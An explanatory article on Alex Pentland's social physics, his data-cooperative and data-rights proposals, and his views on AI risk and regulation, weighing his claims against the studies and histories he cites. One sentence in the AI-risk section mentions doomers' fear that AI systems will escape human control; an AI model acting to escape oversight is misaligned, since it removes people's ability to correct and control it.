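# Alex "Sandy" Pentland on data governance and human-centered AI

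## Who is Alex Pentland, and what does "social physics" claim?

Alex "Sandy" Pentland is an American computer scientist who studies how people influence one another, using behavioral data from phones, wearable sensors and online platforms. He joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1986, became academic head of its Media Lab, and did early work on wearable computing. He also founded MIT Connection Science, a program that uses large datasets and AI to study society. In spring 2024 he joined Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) as a center fellow, and he still holds a chair at MIT. His book *Social Physics* (2014) presents a theory of how habits and ideas spread. It also argues for a New Deal on Data, his proposal that people hold rights over data about themselves. A later book, *Shared Wisdom* (2025), discusses AI.

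Pentland has advised both companies that collect personal data and bodies that shape the rules for it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where he leads research on digital society, lists past advisory posts at Google, AT&T, Telefónica and the office of the UN Secretary-General, and a current one at the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority Lab. In 2008 he began co-leading discussions at Davos. According to *Digital Economy Lab Fellow Alex "Sandy" Pentland* (2024), a profile from his employer, Stanford HAI, many people regard those discussions as the origin of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. The profile also credits a spin-off from his group with open-source identity and authentication tools that most smartphones now contain.

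### From copying to tuning

Auguste Comte, the founder of modern sociology, coined the phrase "social physics" in the nineteenth century while looking for universal laws of society, as a reviewer in the Stanford Social Innovation Review notes. Pentland revives that ambition with better measuring tools. As Nicholas Carr summarizes Pentland's reasoning in MIT Technology Review's *The Limits of Social Engineering* (2014), sociologists have had to rely on small samples and people's faulty memories of whom they met and when, whereas phones, payment cards and social media record such things directly.

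Pentland's theory starts from the claim that "almost all of our day-to-day actions are habitual" and that people acquire most of these habits by watching others. In a Harvard Business Review article, *Beyond the Echo Chamber* (2013), he suggested that copying might help because a group that pools many people's ideas tends to decide better than one person alone. He added that copying helps only while members know different things. People also copy more when their own information is weak, as investors do when they cannot tell which way a market is heading.

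Pentland uses "idea flow" to mean the spread of behaviors and beliefs through a social network. He divides it into engagement (contact within a group) and exploration (contact outside it). People with too little contact must work everything out alone. If they have too much contact inside one circle, they keep hearing slightly altered versions of the same ideas and mistake the repetition for independent agreement. Pentland expects people to make the best decisions somewhere between these extremes.

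His group built the sociometric badge, an electronic ID card worn around the neck, to measure idea flow inside companies. Its microphone, location sensor and accelerometer log where wearers go, whom they talk to and in what tone of voice. Pentland reports that one company saved $15 million a year after it changed the timing of coffee breaks so employees could talk more, and that another raised productivity by an estimated 5 percent with longer lunch tables. He describes no comparison group for either figure.

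The last step of the theory moves from describing behavior to changing it. If people respond mainly to their peers, rewarding someone's peers may change that person's behavior more than rewarding the person directly. Pentland calls such adjustments "tuning" a network.

### Copying among currency traders

The main evidence for a happy medium comes from eToro, an online brokerage where people trade currencies with their own money and can see one another's trades, past returns and follower counts. Users can trade on their own, copy one of another user's trades, or "mirror" another trader, automatically copying all of that trader's trades.

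*Decoding Social Influence and the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Pan, Altshuler and Pentland, 2012) analyzed 5.8 million eToro trades made between August 2010 and January 2012. The average trade lost 2.8 percent of its position, and only 16 percent of users made a profit. In euro–dollar trading, however, mirror trades earned a small positive return on average.

Followers were worse at choosing traders than that result suggests. The researchers built one portfolio from the traders with the best past returns and another from those with the most followers. The two did about equally well with five or ten traders in each, but with fifty, the portfolio of most-followed traders did clearly worse. Among the 300 most-followed traders, rank by number of followers had little to do with returns except at the very top.

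When independent traders leaned toward buying or selling, people who copied individual trades also leaned further the same way, with a fitted slope of 1.37. Pan and colleagues model this with a trader whose probability of buying, *p*, rises by *a* after consulting a peer who favors buying and falls by *a* after consulting one who favors selling. The expected probability after consultation is (2*a* + 1)*p* − *a*, so a slope of 1.37 makes *a* about 0.19. In their example, social exposure raises the share of a crowd that favors selling from 60 to 80 percent, but their equation gives only about 64 percent.

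Pentland was more confident in Harvard Business Review. Using data on almost 10 million trades by 1.6 million users in 2011, he wrote that traders with a balanced and diverse set of contacts earned returns 30 percent higher than both isolated traders and those who followed the herd. The 2012 paper contains no such comparison, and the percentage is hard to interpret without the underlying returns, since most users in that paper lost money. He also described an experiment that used small incentives to draw isolated traders toward others and steer over-connected traders away from their usual circle. He reported that it raised the profitability of social traders by more than six percentage points. Such an experiment could show cause, but he did not give the number of traders or mention a control group. By then, he and Altshuler had founded a company, Athena Wisdom, based on the method.

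Later eToro research co-authored by Pentland is much less favorable to copying. *When Influence Misleads* (Joseph, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) studied 164,634 traders from April to October 2013. Traders who never mirrored anyone gained an average of 1.15 basis points (hundredths of a percent), while those who did lost an average of 10.98. The paper acknowledges that poor traders may be more inclined to copy, but that cannot easily explain the whole gap, because within the mirroring group, mirrored trades lost 61 basis points and self-chosen trades lost about 7.

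The trouble was that they chose whom to copy mainly by popularity rather than recent returns. In a statistical model of mirroring decisions, with both factors on a common scale, popularity had a coefficient of 15.68 and recent returns had 0.34. Yet the two were only weakly correlated (0.11 on average). An earlier analysis of 57,455 users, *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference* (2016), found the same heavy reliance on social information but interpreted it more favorably, as a way for a crowd to reach rational decisions even if no member weighs all the evidence. The 2013 losses count against that interpretation, at least for this market in those months.

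The data still fit one part of Pentland's theory, his emphasis on exploration. Traders who frequently changed whom they mirrored did better than those who stuck with the same people. But this is a correlation, because nobody assigned traders to their networks or habits in these datasets. More skilled traders may also switch more often.

### Turn-taking and group intelligence

Pentland's case for conversation in which everyone takes part rests largely on a laboratory study. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris, Pentland and colleagues placed 699 people in 192 groups of two to five and gave them varied tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores in a first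 set of 40 groups and 44 percent in a second set of 152. The researchers called this factor collective intelligence, or *c*, by analogy with general intelligence in individuals. It predicted how well the first set of groups later played checkers against a computer (a correlation of .52, where 1 would be perfect). Members' average intelligence was only weakly correlated with *c* across both sets (.15).

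The turn-taking result comes from the subset of groups that wore badges recording who spoke when. Pentland's lab had designed the badges, MIT News reported. In these groups, *c* was lower where a few people dominated the conversation. Its correlation with unevenness in speaking turns was −.41, which accounts for about a sixth of the variation in *c*. Members' average score on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes correlated with *c* at .26, and the proportion of women at .23. When the researchers analyzed all three measures together, only the eyes test remained statistically significant. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, most people often score near the top of that test, which then separates them poorly.

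Woolley and colleagues assigned people to groups at random but did not tell any group how to share speaking turns, so the finding is a correlation. Equal turns might make a group more capable, but it is just as possible that capable groups find it easier to share turns.

The evidence that *c* exists depends a good deal on who tested for it. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) gathered 14 studies covering 1,359 groups. Woolley and affiliated researchers reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed partly or wholly. Across the samples that measured later performance, *c* correlated with it at .26, half its correlation with performance on the original checkers task. About 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably.

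In 2021 Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, combined 22 of their own studies and again found one factor, which explained 44 percent of the variation. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, call this the strongest support for *c* but object that it left out other research teams' tests, most of which contradict its finding. Their own experiment put 85 Australian students into 29 groups. Two factors fitted the scores better than one, and uneven speaking turns had a slightly positive correlation with group scores (.19) that was not significantly different from zero. Although the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −.19 to .52, which excludes the original −.41. Equal turn-taking may still be good for other reasons, such as fairness, but the evidence that it makes groups smarter is weak.

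### Paying a person's friends

The fitness experiment tests Pentland's idea of tuning more directly. Aharony, Pan and colleagues (*The Social fMRI*, 2011) recruited 130 adults living in a community of couples next to a North American university. They gave them phones that logged more than 25 kinds of signal, including location, calls and movement. Between October and December 2010, 108 of the participants joined a program to increase their physical activity, which the phones' accelerometers measured.

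*Are You Your Friends' Friend?* (Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues, 2016) explains the three conditions. People in the control group saw their own progress and earned money for it. In "Peer See", participants also saw the progress of two "buddies" but were still paid for their own. In "Peer Reward", a participant's payment depended entirely on how much the two buddies improved, so each person had a reason to encourage their buddies.

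Both social conditions outperformed the control group, and Aharony and colleagues concluded that Peer Reward in particular produced more activity per dollar. Because the researchers set the conditions and paid the control group too, the comparison is evidence that the social arrangement caused the difference. However, the study covered only about a hundred volunteers in one close-knit community over a single autumn.

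The effect also depended on whether participants and their buddies considered each other friends. Almaatouq and colleagues, including Pentland, reanalyzed data from 76 participants and found the largest gains when each named the other as a friend (a coefficient of 0.44). The coefficient was 0.31 when only the buddy named the participant, and 0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when only the participant named the buddy. Only 45 percent of the friendships in the community were mutual. This finding is correlational, since the researchers did not create the friendships.

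A separate field experiment raises the question of whether people imitate their peers or coordinate with them. Babcock, Bedard and colleagues (2019) offered some college freshmen money for visiting the gym. Students who received the offer went even more often if their best friend had received it too, and the friends went together. A best friend's offer had no effect on students who had not received one themselves. If people only copied what they saw, those students should also have gone more often, so the behavior looks more like coordination than imitation.

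### What the critics object to

Carr accepts that peers influence behavior and asks what determines who those peers are. He argues in MIT Technology Review that history, economics, power and prejudice shape the norms that Pentland measures, and that money, origins and appearance limit people's choice of company. Pentland regards classes as "oversimplified stereotypes" of overlapping peer groups, and thinks shared norms define those groups better than income does. Carr thinks a model that takes the existing pattern of influence as given will lead planners to "optimize the status quo rather than challenge it."

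None of the three studies can refute him, because none varied wealth or status. One of Pentland's own papers lends the criticism some support. In it, Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that many one-sided friendships are aspirational, with people claiming as friends those who rank above them. If so, hierarchy already shapes the network before anyone tunes it.

The reviewer in the Stanford Social Innovation Review admired the breadth of the data but doubted the central premise that the structure of a network matters more than what passes through it. The reviewer argued that people react to what others tell them, and that structure "tells only part of the story". The later eToro results support this. Traders went wrong by acting on information about popularity instead of returns, and a map of who followed whom would not have revealed the mistake.

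Shoshana Zuboff, who long taught at Harvard Business School, objects that Pentland's program steers behavior from outside, at the expense of people's capacity to decide for themselves. Her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* describes an economy that takes control of people's data away from them and "threatens to cost us our humanity". She calls the use of technology to know people so well that their behavior becomes predictable and profitable "instrumentarian power". *Economies of Surveillance*, a review of her book in the Harvard Law Review, finds her account of the harms persuasive but her rhetoric overheated, and faults her for giving little attention to the benefits of these technologies or to the dangers of handing the state control over them.

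In *On Surveillance Capitalism, Instrumentarian Power, and Social Physics*, the philosopher Mathias Risse (2023) treats the two thinkers together and defines Pentland's term neutrally, as the potential of quantitative social science to put big data to beneficial use. He argues that a promising vision for a digital society requires not only rights but also a strong form of democracy and a theory of distributive justice. That is a problem for Pentland, whose answer to fears of surveillance consists largely of rights. Pentland offered the New Deal on Data in *Social Physics*, and in 2024 he told Stanford HAI that earlier waves of AI had allowed "a surveillance society" and that the remedy was privacy and ownership rights over data.

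On free will, Pentland concedes in the book that his models leave out conscious thought and so can give only probabilities. This answers the criticism that he thinks people are fully predictable, but not Zuboff's criticism, because an organization can shift a population's behavior without being able to predict what any one member will do.

### Designing for groups

If the theory is even partly right, engineers should design for groups rather than isolated users, and what a platform reveals about other people is one of the most important choices its designers make. In a simulation that Joseph and colleagues calibrated to eToro, overall returns rose by 6.6 percent when traders gave popularity 10 percent less weight relative to performance. On incentives, the fitness study suggests that a health app that pairs people for mutual support should not rely on one person's word that the other is a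 friend. Almaatouq and colleagues propose choosing partners by their position in the wider friendship network instead.

Such designs give considerable power to whoever chooses the goal. The participants in the fitness study had volunteered for a program to make them more active and knew what the payments were for. Users of a trading site or a social network may not have agreed to anything comparable, and the company doing the tuning usually owns the data that make it possible.

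## How would data cooperatives and trust frameworks give people control of their data?

To counter the power of companies that own behavioral data, Pentland first proposed rights for individuals. He later came to think that people need organizations to exercise those rights for them. He favors data cooperatives, member-owned organizations that manage their members' data and owe them a duty of loyalty. That duty means a cooperative must act in its members' interest and may not secretly profit at their expense.

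### From individual to collective rights

Pentland (2009) set out the New Deal on Data in *Reality Mining of Mobile Communications*, published in a World Economic Forum report. He borrowed three rights from the English common law of ownership. People would possess their data, with companies acting like a Swiss bank from which customers can withdraw at any time. They would control how it is used, with companies needing their opt-in consent. They could also destroy it or move it elsewhere. In tension with these rights, he also argued that policy should encourage the pooling of "massive amounts of anonymous data" for public purposes such as spotting disease outbreaks.

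Full control was never practical because companies need some personal data to operate, such as an address to deliver a parcel. Two years later, Pentland (2011) narrowed the proposal in *Society's Nervous System*. People would own a copy of the data about them, while companies kept the data they needed for legitimate operations. He expected a market in personal data to follow, much as land rights make a market in land possible.

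By 2019 Pentland was instead arguing that people should exercise their data rights collectively, through representatives with a legal duty to them. *Data Cooperatives* (Pentland, Hardjono and colleagues, 2019), a white paper written with staff of MIT's credit union and UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, called for a move away from an "individualized asset-based understanding of data control". In *The Data Economy We Need*, an Oliver Wyman Forum interview, Pentland justified the collective approach by saying that data are too complicated for anyone to manage alone, himself included, and that their value comes from aggregates. A cooperative's size also gives it bargaining power. Hospitals often make it difficult for patients to obtain their records, but Pentland told MIT Sloan that a cooperative asking for 10,000 records would be harder to sidestep.

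The idea became part of a larger plan in *Building the New Economy*, which appeared as an open draft in 2020 and in print in 2021. In it, Pentland, Lipton and Hardjono treat data as a new kind of capital and combine cooperatives with proposals for digital currencies and automated legal systems. In *Data Cooperatives*, Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025) distinguish a data union, which bargains with outsiders, from a data cooperative, which mainly governs how its own members' data are used. Pentland, who also uses the name "data union", wants one organization to do both.

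### The Forum talks and European law

The claim that the Davos talks led to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also appears in Pentland's official MIT Media Lab biography. He made it himself in FutureScot's *Time to take back control of our data*, where he dated his first proposal to the Forum to 2007. An earlier, more modest claim, that the talks had produced an American privacy bill of rights and an EU commissioner's declaration on data ownership, appears in IAPP's *Privacy challenges eased when users are in control* (2012), a summary of one of his blog posts.

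Pentland wrote in 2011 that he had persuaded the Forum to bring company heads together with American and EU regulators. But the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) traces the law back to a 1995 directive, which built on a 1981 Council of Europe convention. The Lisbon Treaty then gave the EU a specific legal basis for data protection rules, and the European Council asked the Commission to review the existing ones.

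EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)11* (2012) reproduces the Commission's reasons for the new law. It describes more than two years of consultation, beginning with a conference in May 2009 and including two public rounds that drew 168 and 305 responses. The Commission lists workshops, roundtables and conferences, but no Forum meeting.

The contents of the law differ from Pentland's proposal too. Its rights to erase data and move it to another service resemble his right of disposal, but the right to erasure extended one already in the 1995 directive. Pentland had asked for people to own their data and for everything to be opt-in, whereas the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right that courts must weigh against others and accepts consent as only one of several grounds for using data. The Davos talks may well have persuaded executives and officials to support a reform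 already under way, but there is little evidence in this record that the talks started it.

### How a cooperative would handle data

The technical design in *Data Cooperatives* (Hardjono and Pentland, 2019) starts with a personal data store for each member, which holds copies of the records that companies and devices generate about that person. Software on the member's phone can collect these copies automatically, or the member can upload files. Members choose whether to keep the store with the cooperative or elsewhere, and can delete data or suspend access.

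A data cooperative is a legal entity whose members elect its leaders and agree on its rules, including who may use the data. Small cooperatives could share computing costs, as small American credit unions already do. Their contracts would have to forbid the computing supplier and its subcontractors from reading or copying members' data.

Hardjono and Pentland say the goal is to learn things that help members, not to "monetize" the data. Ride-share drivers, for example, could compare their pay across routes and areas. In another of their examples, the cooperative might work out from location data that some members are neglecting their health, and intervene. Those members might not welcome this, even though the cooperative owes them a duty of loyalty.

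Outsiders would query the data through Open Algorithms (OPAL), which AIhub's *Book review* (2020) credits to the MIT Media Lab, Imperial College London, the telecom company Orange, the World Economic Forum and the Data-Pop Alliance. A researcher or company selects an algorithm that experts have already checked for bias and privacy risks, and the cooperative explains the algorithm to members and asks their permission to run it. The algorithm runs where the data are stored, so the researcher or company never receives the records and by default gets only an aggregate answer. An answer about a particular person requires that person's informed consent.

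Pentland relies on a trust framework to settle who is responsible when someone breaks the rules, because software cannot determine this. A trust framework is a shared set of technical standards and contract rules that binds everyone who exchanges identities or data in a network. *An Overview of Trust Standards for Communication Networks and Future Digital World* (2022) lists four components, taken from American government guidance: system rules, a legal structure, a way to establish that participants conform, and a way to recognize those that do. Participants use the legal structure to settle who is liable for what.

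Hardjono and Pentland build on User-Managed Access, a protocol for granting permissions online. The more common protocol, OAuth 2.0, covers only the data's owner, the service that authorizes access and the party asking for it. But a cloud company may run the software for any of them and handle the data without having agreed to any terms. User-Managed Access treats these operators as separate legal parties. Each must prove its identity and accept the terms of use before it gets an access token, and it accepts further terms by continuing to the next step of the exchange. After a leak, the cooperative would at least know who had access and what they had promised.

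For example, when someone applies for a car loan, the lender wants to know their income and spending over the past five years. American lenders usually get this information from a credit-reporting company. The applicant could instead ask the cooperative to run an approved algorithm on their data store and send the lender a digitally signed statement of the result. The statement would expire quickly, and its terms would limit its use to that application.

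Members also need to be able to check what was done with their data. *Decentralized Data Infrastructures for the New Digital Economy* (Hardjono, 2021) therefore includes continuous auditing among the design goals, with verifiable evidence of how members' data were used and by which algorithm. Pentland's example of good practice is Estonia, where citizens can see who has requested their records (MIT IDE, *How to Create a Social Contract for the Digital World*, 2019).

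### Why removing names is not enough

Deleting the names and publishing the records would be simpler but unsafe. In *Unique in the Shopping Mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli, Singh and Pentland (2015) examined three months of credit card transactions by 1.1 million people. The data contained no names or account numbers, but knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90 percent of the cardholders. Knowing roughly what each purchase cost made it easier.

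The researchers counted unique patterns and did not attach names to them. But anyone who knew from receipts or social media where a person had shopped on four occasions could probably find that person's record and read the rest of their purchases. This makes Pentland's 2009 plan to pool "anonymous" data look much riskier, at least where the pool contains individual records.

Averages can also reveal an individual's data. Suppose a cooperative of 1,000 drivers reports that their mean pay is exactly $21.00 an hour. A second query leaves out one driver and returns exactly $20.99. Hourly pay totals 1,000 × $21.00 = $21,000.00 for the first group and 999 × $20.99 = $20,969.01 for the second. The difference, $30.99, is the omitted driver's hourly pay. A rule that lets only aggregates leave the cooperative would allow both answers, because each is an average over a large group.

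Rounding offers some protection. If the cooperative had rounded both means to the nearest cent, the snooper would know only that the driver earned between about $21 and $41. In a group of ten drivers, though, the same trick would reveal a driver's pay to within ten cents.

The cooperative could refuse any query that overlaps too closely with an earlier one, but it would have to track every past query and guess which customers were comparing answers. It could also add random noise to its answers. An error of about ten cents hardly matters to someone who wants to know average pay. But the snooper's subtraction multiplies each mean, along with its error, by about a thousand, so the resulting estimate would typically be off by $100 or more.

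Noise also has to be combined with a query limit, because someone who could repeat both queries 10,000 times and average the answers would reduce the error by a factor of 100. Hardjono and Pentland require that answers not allow anyone to re-identify members, but their paper does not specify query limits or noise as the way to prevent it.

### What the earlier cooperatives depended on

Pentland bases his confidence that cooperatives can stand up to large companies mainly on history. In SuperDataScience's *Why AI Keeps Failing Society, with Stanford Professor Alex “Sandy” Pentland*, he says that farming communities broke the monopoly of eastern banks by starting their own banks. He says that the same cooperatives went on to build most of the American electric grid "because the government wasn't doing it", and that workers then followed their example and formed unions.

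Government did much more than this account suggests. Rural electric cooperatives spread mostly after 1935, when the federal Rural Electrification Administration began to offer cheap loans. They own a large share of the country's distribution lines because their territory is thinly populated, but they serve only about one American in eight. Congress also supported farm lending by creating the federal land banks in 1916, and the Treasury supplied most of their initial capital.

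Law mattered as much as money in the growth of credit unions and trade unions. Credit unions grew under state laws and a 1934 act that allowed federal charters. Trade unions gained from the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which required employers to bargain with a union that a majority of their workers had chosen. The 2019 white paper wrongly says that trade unions were "federally chartered" too.

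Pentland says in the same interview that people eventually changed the labor laws, and the white paper calls for workers' data rights to be written into law. But he tends to present legal change as something people win after they organize, whereas most rural electric cooperatives needed public credit to build their lines. To follow these precedents, data cooperatives will probably need public money to start and a law that obliges companies to deal with them. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 recognized data cooperatives as a type of intermediary but did not oblige companies to bargain with them.

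Data cooperatives also have less to withhold than workers who can stop a factory by walking out, because companies keep the data they have already collected. Malchik and Feigenbaum (2022), in *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops*, look for leverage in people's attention instead. A cooperative would label websites that have features such as pop-ups or cookie banners, and a search tool would rank those sites lower in its members' results. This amounts to a continuous boycott that takes members little effort. It would pressure publishers only if a great many people used the tool.

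### Would companies and users take part?

Carr, who criticized social physics mainly over class and power, also doubted the New Deal on Data. He wrote in MIT Technology Review that it was hard to imagine internet companies giving up ownership of data so important to their competitive advantage.

Pentland's 2011 version partly meets this objection, because companies only have to hand over copies. He conceded that making them do so would take either extensive regulation or audited markets, and he preferred markets. In Europe, regulation has done more than markets, since the GDPR entitles people to copies of their data. Letting companies keep their data makes the plan acceptable to them but also weakens it. Drivers with copies of their records can check whether they are paid fairly, but the platform still has all the data it had about them before.

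Users may be harder to persuade than companies. Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues (2012), in *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures*, describe a wave of businesses in the late 1990s that offered to store people's data and negotiate on their behalf. All the commercial ventures failed within five years, and later projects revived the idea with very similar arguments. Centralized services have lower costs and can detect fraud and spam more easily because they have access to all the data at once. Decentralized ones typically require people to install software and make more decisions.

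A cooperative could make most of those decisions for its members. Pentland and Hardjono proposed that credit unions, which already had almost 100 million American members, take on this role. They thought adoption could be "surprisingly quick and easy" because credit unions share software. MIT Sloan later reported that several states had asked credit unions to look into the idea but that it had yet to gain a foothold, which Pentland attributed to credit unions being "conservative".

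Even a popular cooperative could lose control over how its members' data is shared if members or companies saw a benefit in bypassing it, a process that Narayanan and colleagues call unraveling. In the loan example, applicants with excellent finances might offer the lender their full records for a better rate. The lender could then suspect anyone who sent only a limited statement, and the next-best applicants would feel pressure to disclose everything too. The cooperative's own rules could not prevent this, but a law against asking for the extra records could.

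The hardest problem may be that data about people who never join a cooperative can be used to make predictions about its members. An insurer with records on a million non-members can learn which habits go with expensive claims, and then needs only a few facts about a member to predict whether that person's claims will be expensive. If the social physics idea that people mostly copy those around them is correct, data about a member's friends will be especially revealing.

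A cooperative with most of the drivers in one city would have less of this problem than one with a small share of a national population, because fewer similar people would remain outside it. Everyone else's protection depends on what companies are allowed to do with a prediction, regardless of whose data it came from. The white paper calls for workers' rights against manipulation, discrimination and unreasonable surveillance. These would help, but people could have them without joining a cooperative.

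### Data cooperatives in practice

When the Oliver Wyman Forum asked Pentland in 2021 whether there were any successful data cooperatives, he replied, "The short answer is not really." He pointed to a great deal of activity, though, including work with musicians who wanted to own their data.

Several cooperatives were already operating by then. Public Seminar's *Data cooperatives for pandemic times* describes two in health care. MIDATA, started in 2015, set out to let people store their health data and decide who could use it, through nonprofit cooperatives that act as fiduciaries for their members. Salus Coop, founded in Barcelona in 2017, aimed to give people control of their health records and make the records easier to share for research.

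Both make their duty to members central, as Pentland proposes. But they were set up to help medical research on terms that patients accept, which is much easier than forcing a large platform to negotiate. Driver's Seat, another of Public Seminar's examples, is closer to Hardjono and Pentland's cooperative of ride-share drivers. Pentland's historical comparison depends on cooperatives having enough members to bargain with and enough income to last, and the founding aims of these three do not show whether any of them has either.

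In April 2025, Mendonça and colleagues still listed coordination, growth and keeping members engaged as the main challenges for data cooperatives. Pentland has since put more of his hopes in AI agents that let members pool what they know to get better prices and avoid scams.

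## Which AI risks worry Pentland, and what regulation follows?

When Pentland moved to Stanford in 2024, he told Stanford HAI he worried that AI was becoming pervasive in medicine, transport and schooling, and that nobody had made sure it would benefit society. He also feared more familiar abuses, such as misinformation and cyberattacks on the financial system. He said he was not worried about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work.

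In Stanford HAI's *Sandy Pentland* (2025), an interview about his book *Shared Wisdom*, Pentland rejected both "doomers" and people who think "we're all going to be lotus eaters", living in idle comfort. He expects people to use AI in many ways, some of them bad, and wants society to discover the bad ones quickly. Because this forecast is about how people will use AI, it does not answer the doomers, many of whom fear that AI systems will escape human control.

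By July 2026 Pentland was also warning of a faster-moving danger, that huge numbers of "perfectly legal" AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, could set off bank runs, price wars or market collapses (Pentland, 2026, *Trusted AI*). He had joined academics working out the details of what he describes as a US–China agreement on trustworthy agents in trade and finance. He would start there because centuries of practice have produced broad agreement on how trade and finance should work. Aligning AI with human values is harder because it means reconciling different cultures, and his approach assumes that this can wait.

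### Three earlier waves of AI

In *Shared Wisdom*, Pentland draws his warnings from history. *AI's missing ingredient*, an excerpt from the book, describes three waves of AI before the present one, each lasting about 20 years. The first used logic and mathematics to solve well-defined problems such as planning delivery routes. The second, in the 1980s, was expert systems, which apply rules of thumb taken from human specialists. Banks used them to replace neighborhood credit managers. The third, in the 2000s, was collaborative filtering, which shows people what similar users liked.

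Pentland told SuperDataScience that expert systems repeatedly failed because their data were bad, conditions changed, or something rare happened. They also centralized decisions. An expert system that works well for the average customer may work badly for everyone else, and the local loan officer who could have made an exception is no longer there.

The excerpt's account of social media is the easiest part to support. Platforms that favor already popular accounts make them even more popular, until a few voices, which Pentland calls "dragons", crowd out the rest. Similarly, traders on eToro chose whom to copy by popularity and lost money.

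His account of banking is less well supported. He links automated lending to the disappearance of more than half of community financial institutions. He also notes that companies less than a year old fell from 12.5 to 8 percent of all companies between 1980 and 2014. But the savings and loan crisis closed many American lenders in those decades, and in 1994 Congress made it easier for banks to operate across state lines, which encouraged mergers. Automation may have hastened the decline, but Pentland does not separate its effect from these other causes.

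### Did optimization bring down the Soviet Union?

In his boldest example, Pentland writes that the Soviet Union adopted Leonid Kantorovich's system to manage its economy and that the system's failure contributed to the country's dissolution. Kantorovich, a mathematician, developed linear programming in 1939 while helping a plywood producer divide work among its machines, and he shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 1975. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, as long as costs and outputs rise in proportion to activity.

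It also depends on truthful reporting. Suppose a planner has 120 tonnes of steel for two tractor factories. The first truthfully reports needing 2 tonnes per tractor. The second needs 1.5 but reports 2.5 to build up a reserve. A program that maximizes the number of tractors sends all the steel to the first factory, which makes 60, although the second could have made 80.

Pentland is right about the bad data, since Soviet managers padded their figures. But managers were already doing this in the 1930s, when planners worked by hand. The state planning committee, Gosplan, relied mainly on "material balances", ledgers that compared the expected supply of each important good with the expected demand. Officials used Kantorovich's methods for particular jobs, such as transport, but never to plan the whole economy.

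Historians of Soviet computing describe a state that failed to automate its planning. In 1962 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov began promoting a national computer network to manage the economy, but the leadership never fully funded it. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Benjamin Peters blames competition among self-interested ministries and officials. Slava Gerovitch's article *InterNyet* (2008) similarly describes ministries building separate systems that kept them in control of their own information.

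The Soviet collapse had other causes, including lower oil revenues, nationalist movements and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. It is good evidence that central planning suffers when people lie to the planners, but AI did not run the Soviet economy, so the collapse is poor evidence about what happens when AI runs one.

### Controlling AI by controlling its data

Pentland saw AI as a way to find and use patterns in data, so in 2024 he proposed controlling it through data privacy and ownership rights. "If you want to control AI, you have to control the data," he told Stanford HAI.

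To enforce such rights, owners have to know where their data went. Three audits that Pentland co-authored with the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI training data, show how hard that is. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use to refine language models. On popular hosting sites, over 70 percent had no stated license. Of the licenses that one site, Hugging Face, did list, 66 percent were in the wrong category, often one more permissive than the dataset's creator intended.

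Website owners have tried to stop AI developers from collecting their text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three large collections of training text. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. In April 2024, 20 to 33 percent of the text from the largest and most important sites was on sites that completely barred at least one major AI or archiving organization, up from less than 3 percent a year earlier. But robots.txt is not legally enforceable. Sites' terms of service may be, though most crawlers ignore them.

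Developers can also train on text that other models have written. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, found that this synthetic text was the fastest-growing source in the datasets they studied. Its volume rose from less than a thousandth of that of online encyclopedia text in 2020 to a tenth in 2024. They also found that 99.8 percent of the text, by volume, carried some non-commercial restriction from its source. Often the reason was that OpenAI or another developer forbids customers to use its models' output to build competing products, which protects the developer but not the people whose writing trained its models.

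Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which makes control through data even harder. A model attempts a math problem or programming task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer generates this data itself, so a data cooperative has nothing to withhold. Models still start from human writing, but the developer may already have trained on it by the time its owners object. Mahari and colleagues call such training "largely irreversible".

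Data rights are more useful when an organization applies AI to a particular person. A hospital's system needs the patient's records no matter how its developer trained it, so a right to refuse access still matters. Such rights fit Pentland's worry about AI in medicine and schooling, but they would do little about a model that can break into computers, since that doesn't require anyone's medical records.

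### Keeping a public record

In 2025 Pentland put more weight on recording what AI systems do. He compares this to accounting, in which a business records who received money and what it was for. Companies would log what their AI did, to whom and with what data, and make these audit trails public. They would keep the records for years, because many of social media's faults appeared only after a long time. He also wants the records to work across borders, since companies may process a request wherever electricity is cheapest.

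Pentland acknowledges that some might fake the records, and points to encryption and zero-knowledge proofs as remedies. One basic safeguard is to give each entry a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry would then change every later code, so anyone who had kept a copy of the latest code would notice. A zero-knowledge proof can show that records obey a rule without revealing them. For instance, a lender might prove that its model never received applicants' race as an input.

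Neither technique can show that the company recorded everything or that its entries were true when it made them. Detecting an omission requires independent evidence. For example, if lenders had to give every applicant a signed receipt, an applicant whose rejection was missing from the trail could use the receipt to prove the omission.

Public trails also conflict with Pentland's work on privacy. His credit card study showed that records can single people out even without names, and a log of what AI did to each person could be far more revealing. One solution would be to publish only totals and proofs, and to reserve individual entries for the person concerned, auditors and courts. But this would prevent members of the public from checking individual decisions for themselves, which Pentland wants them to be able to do.

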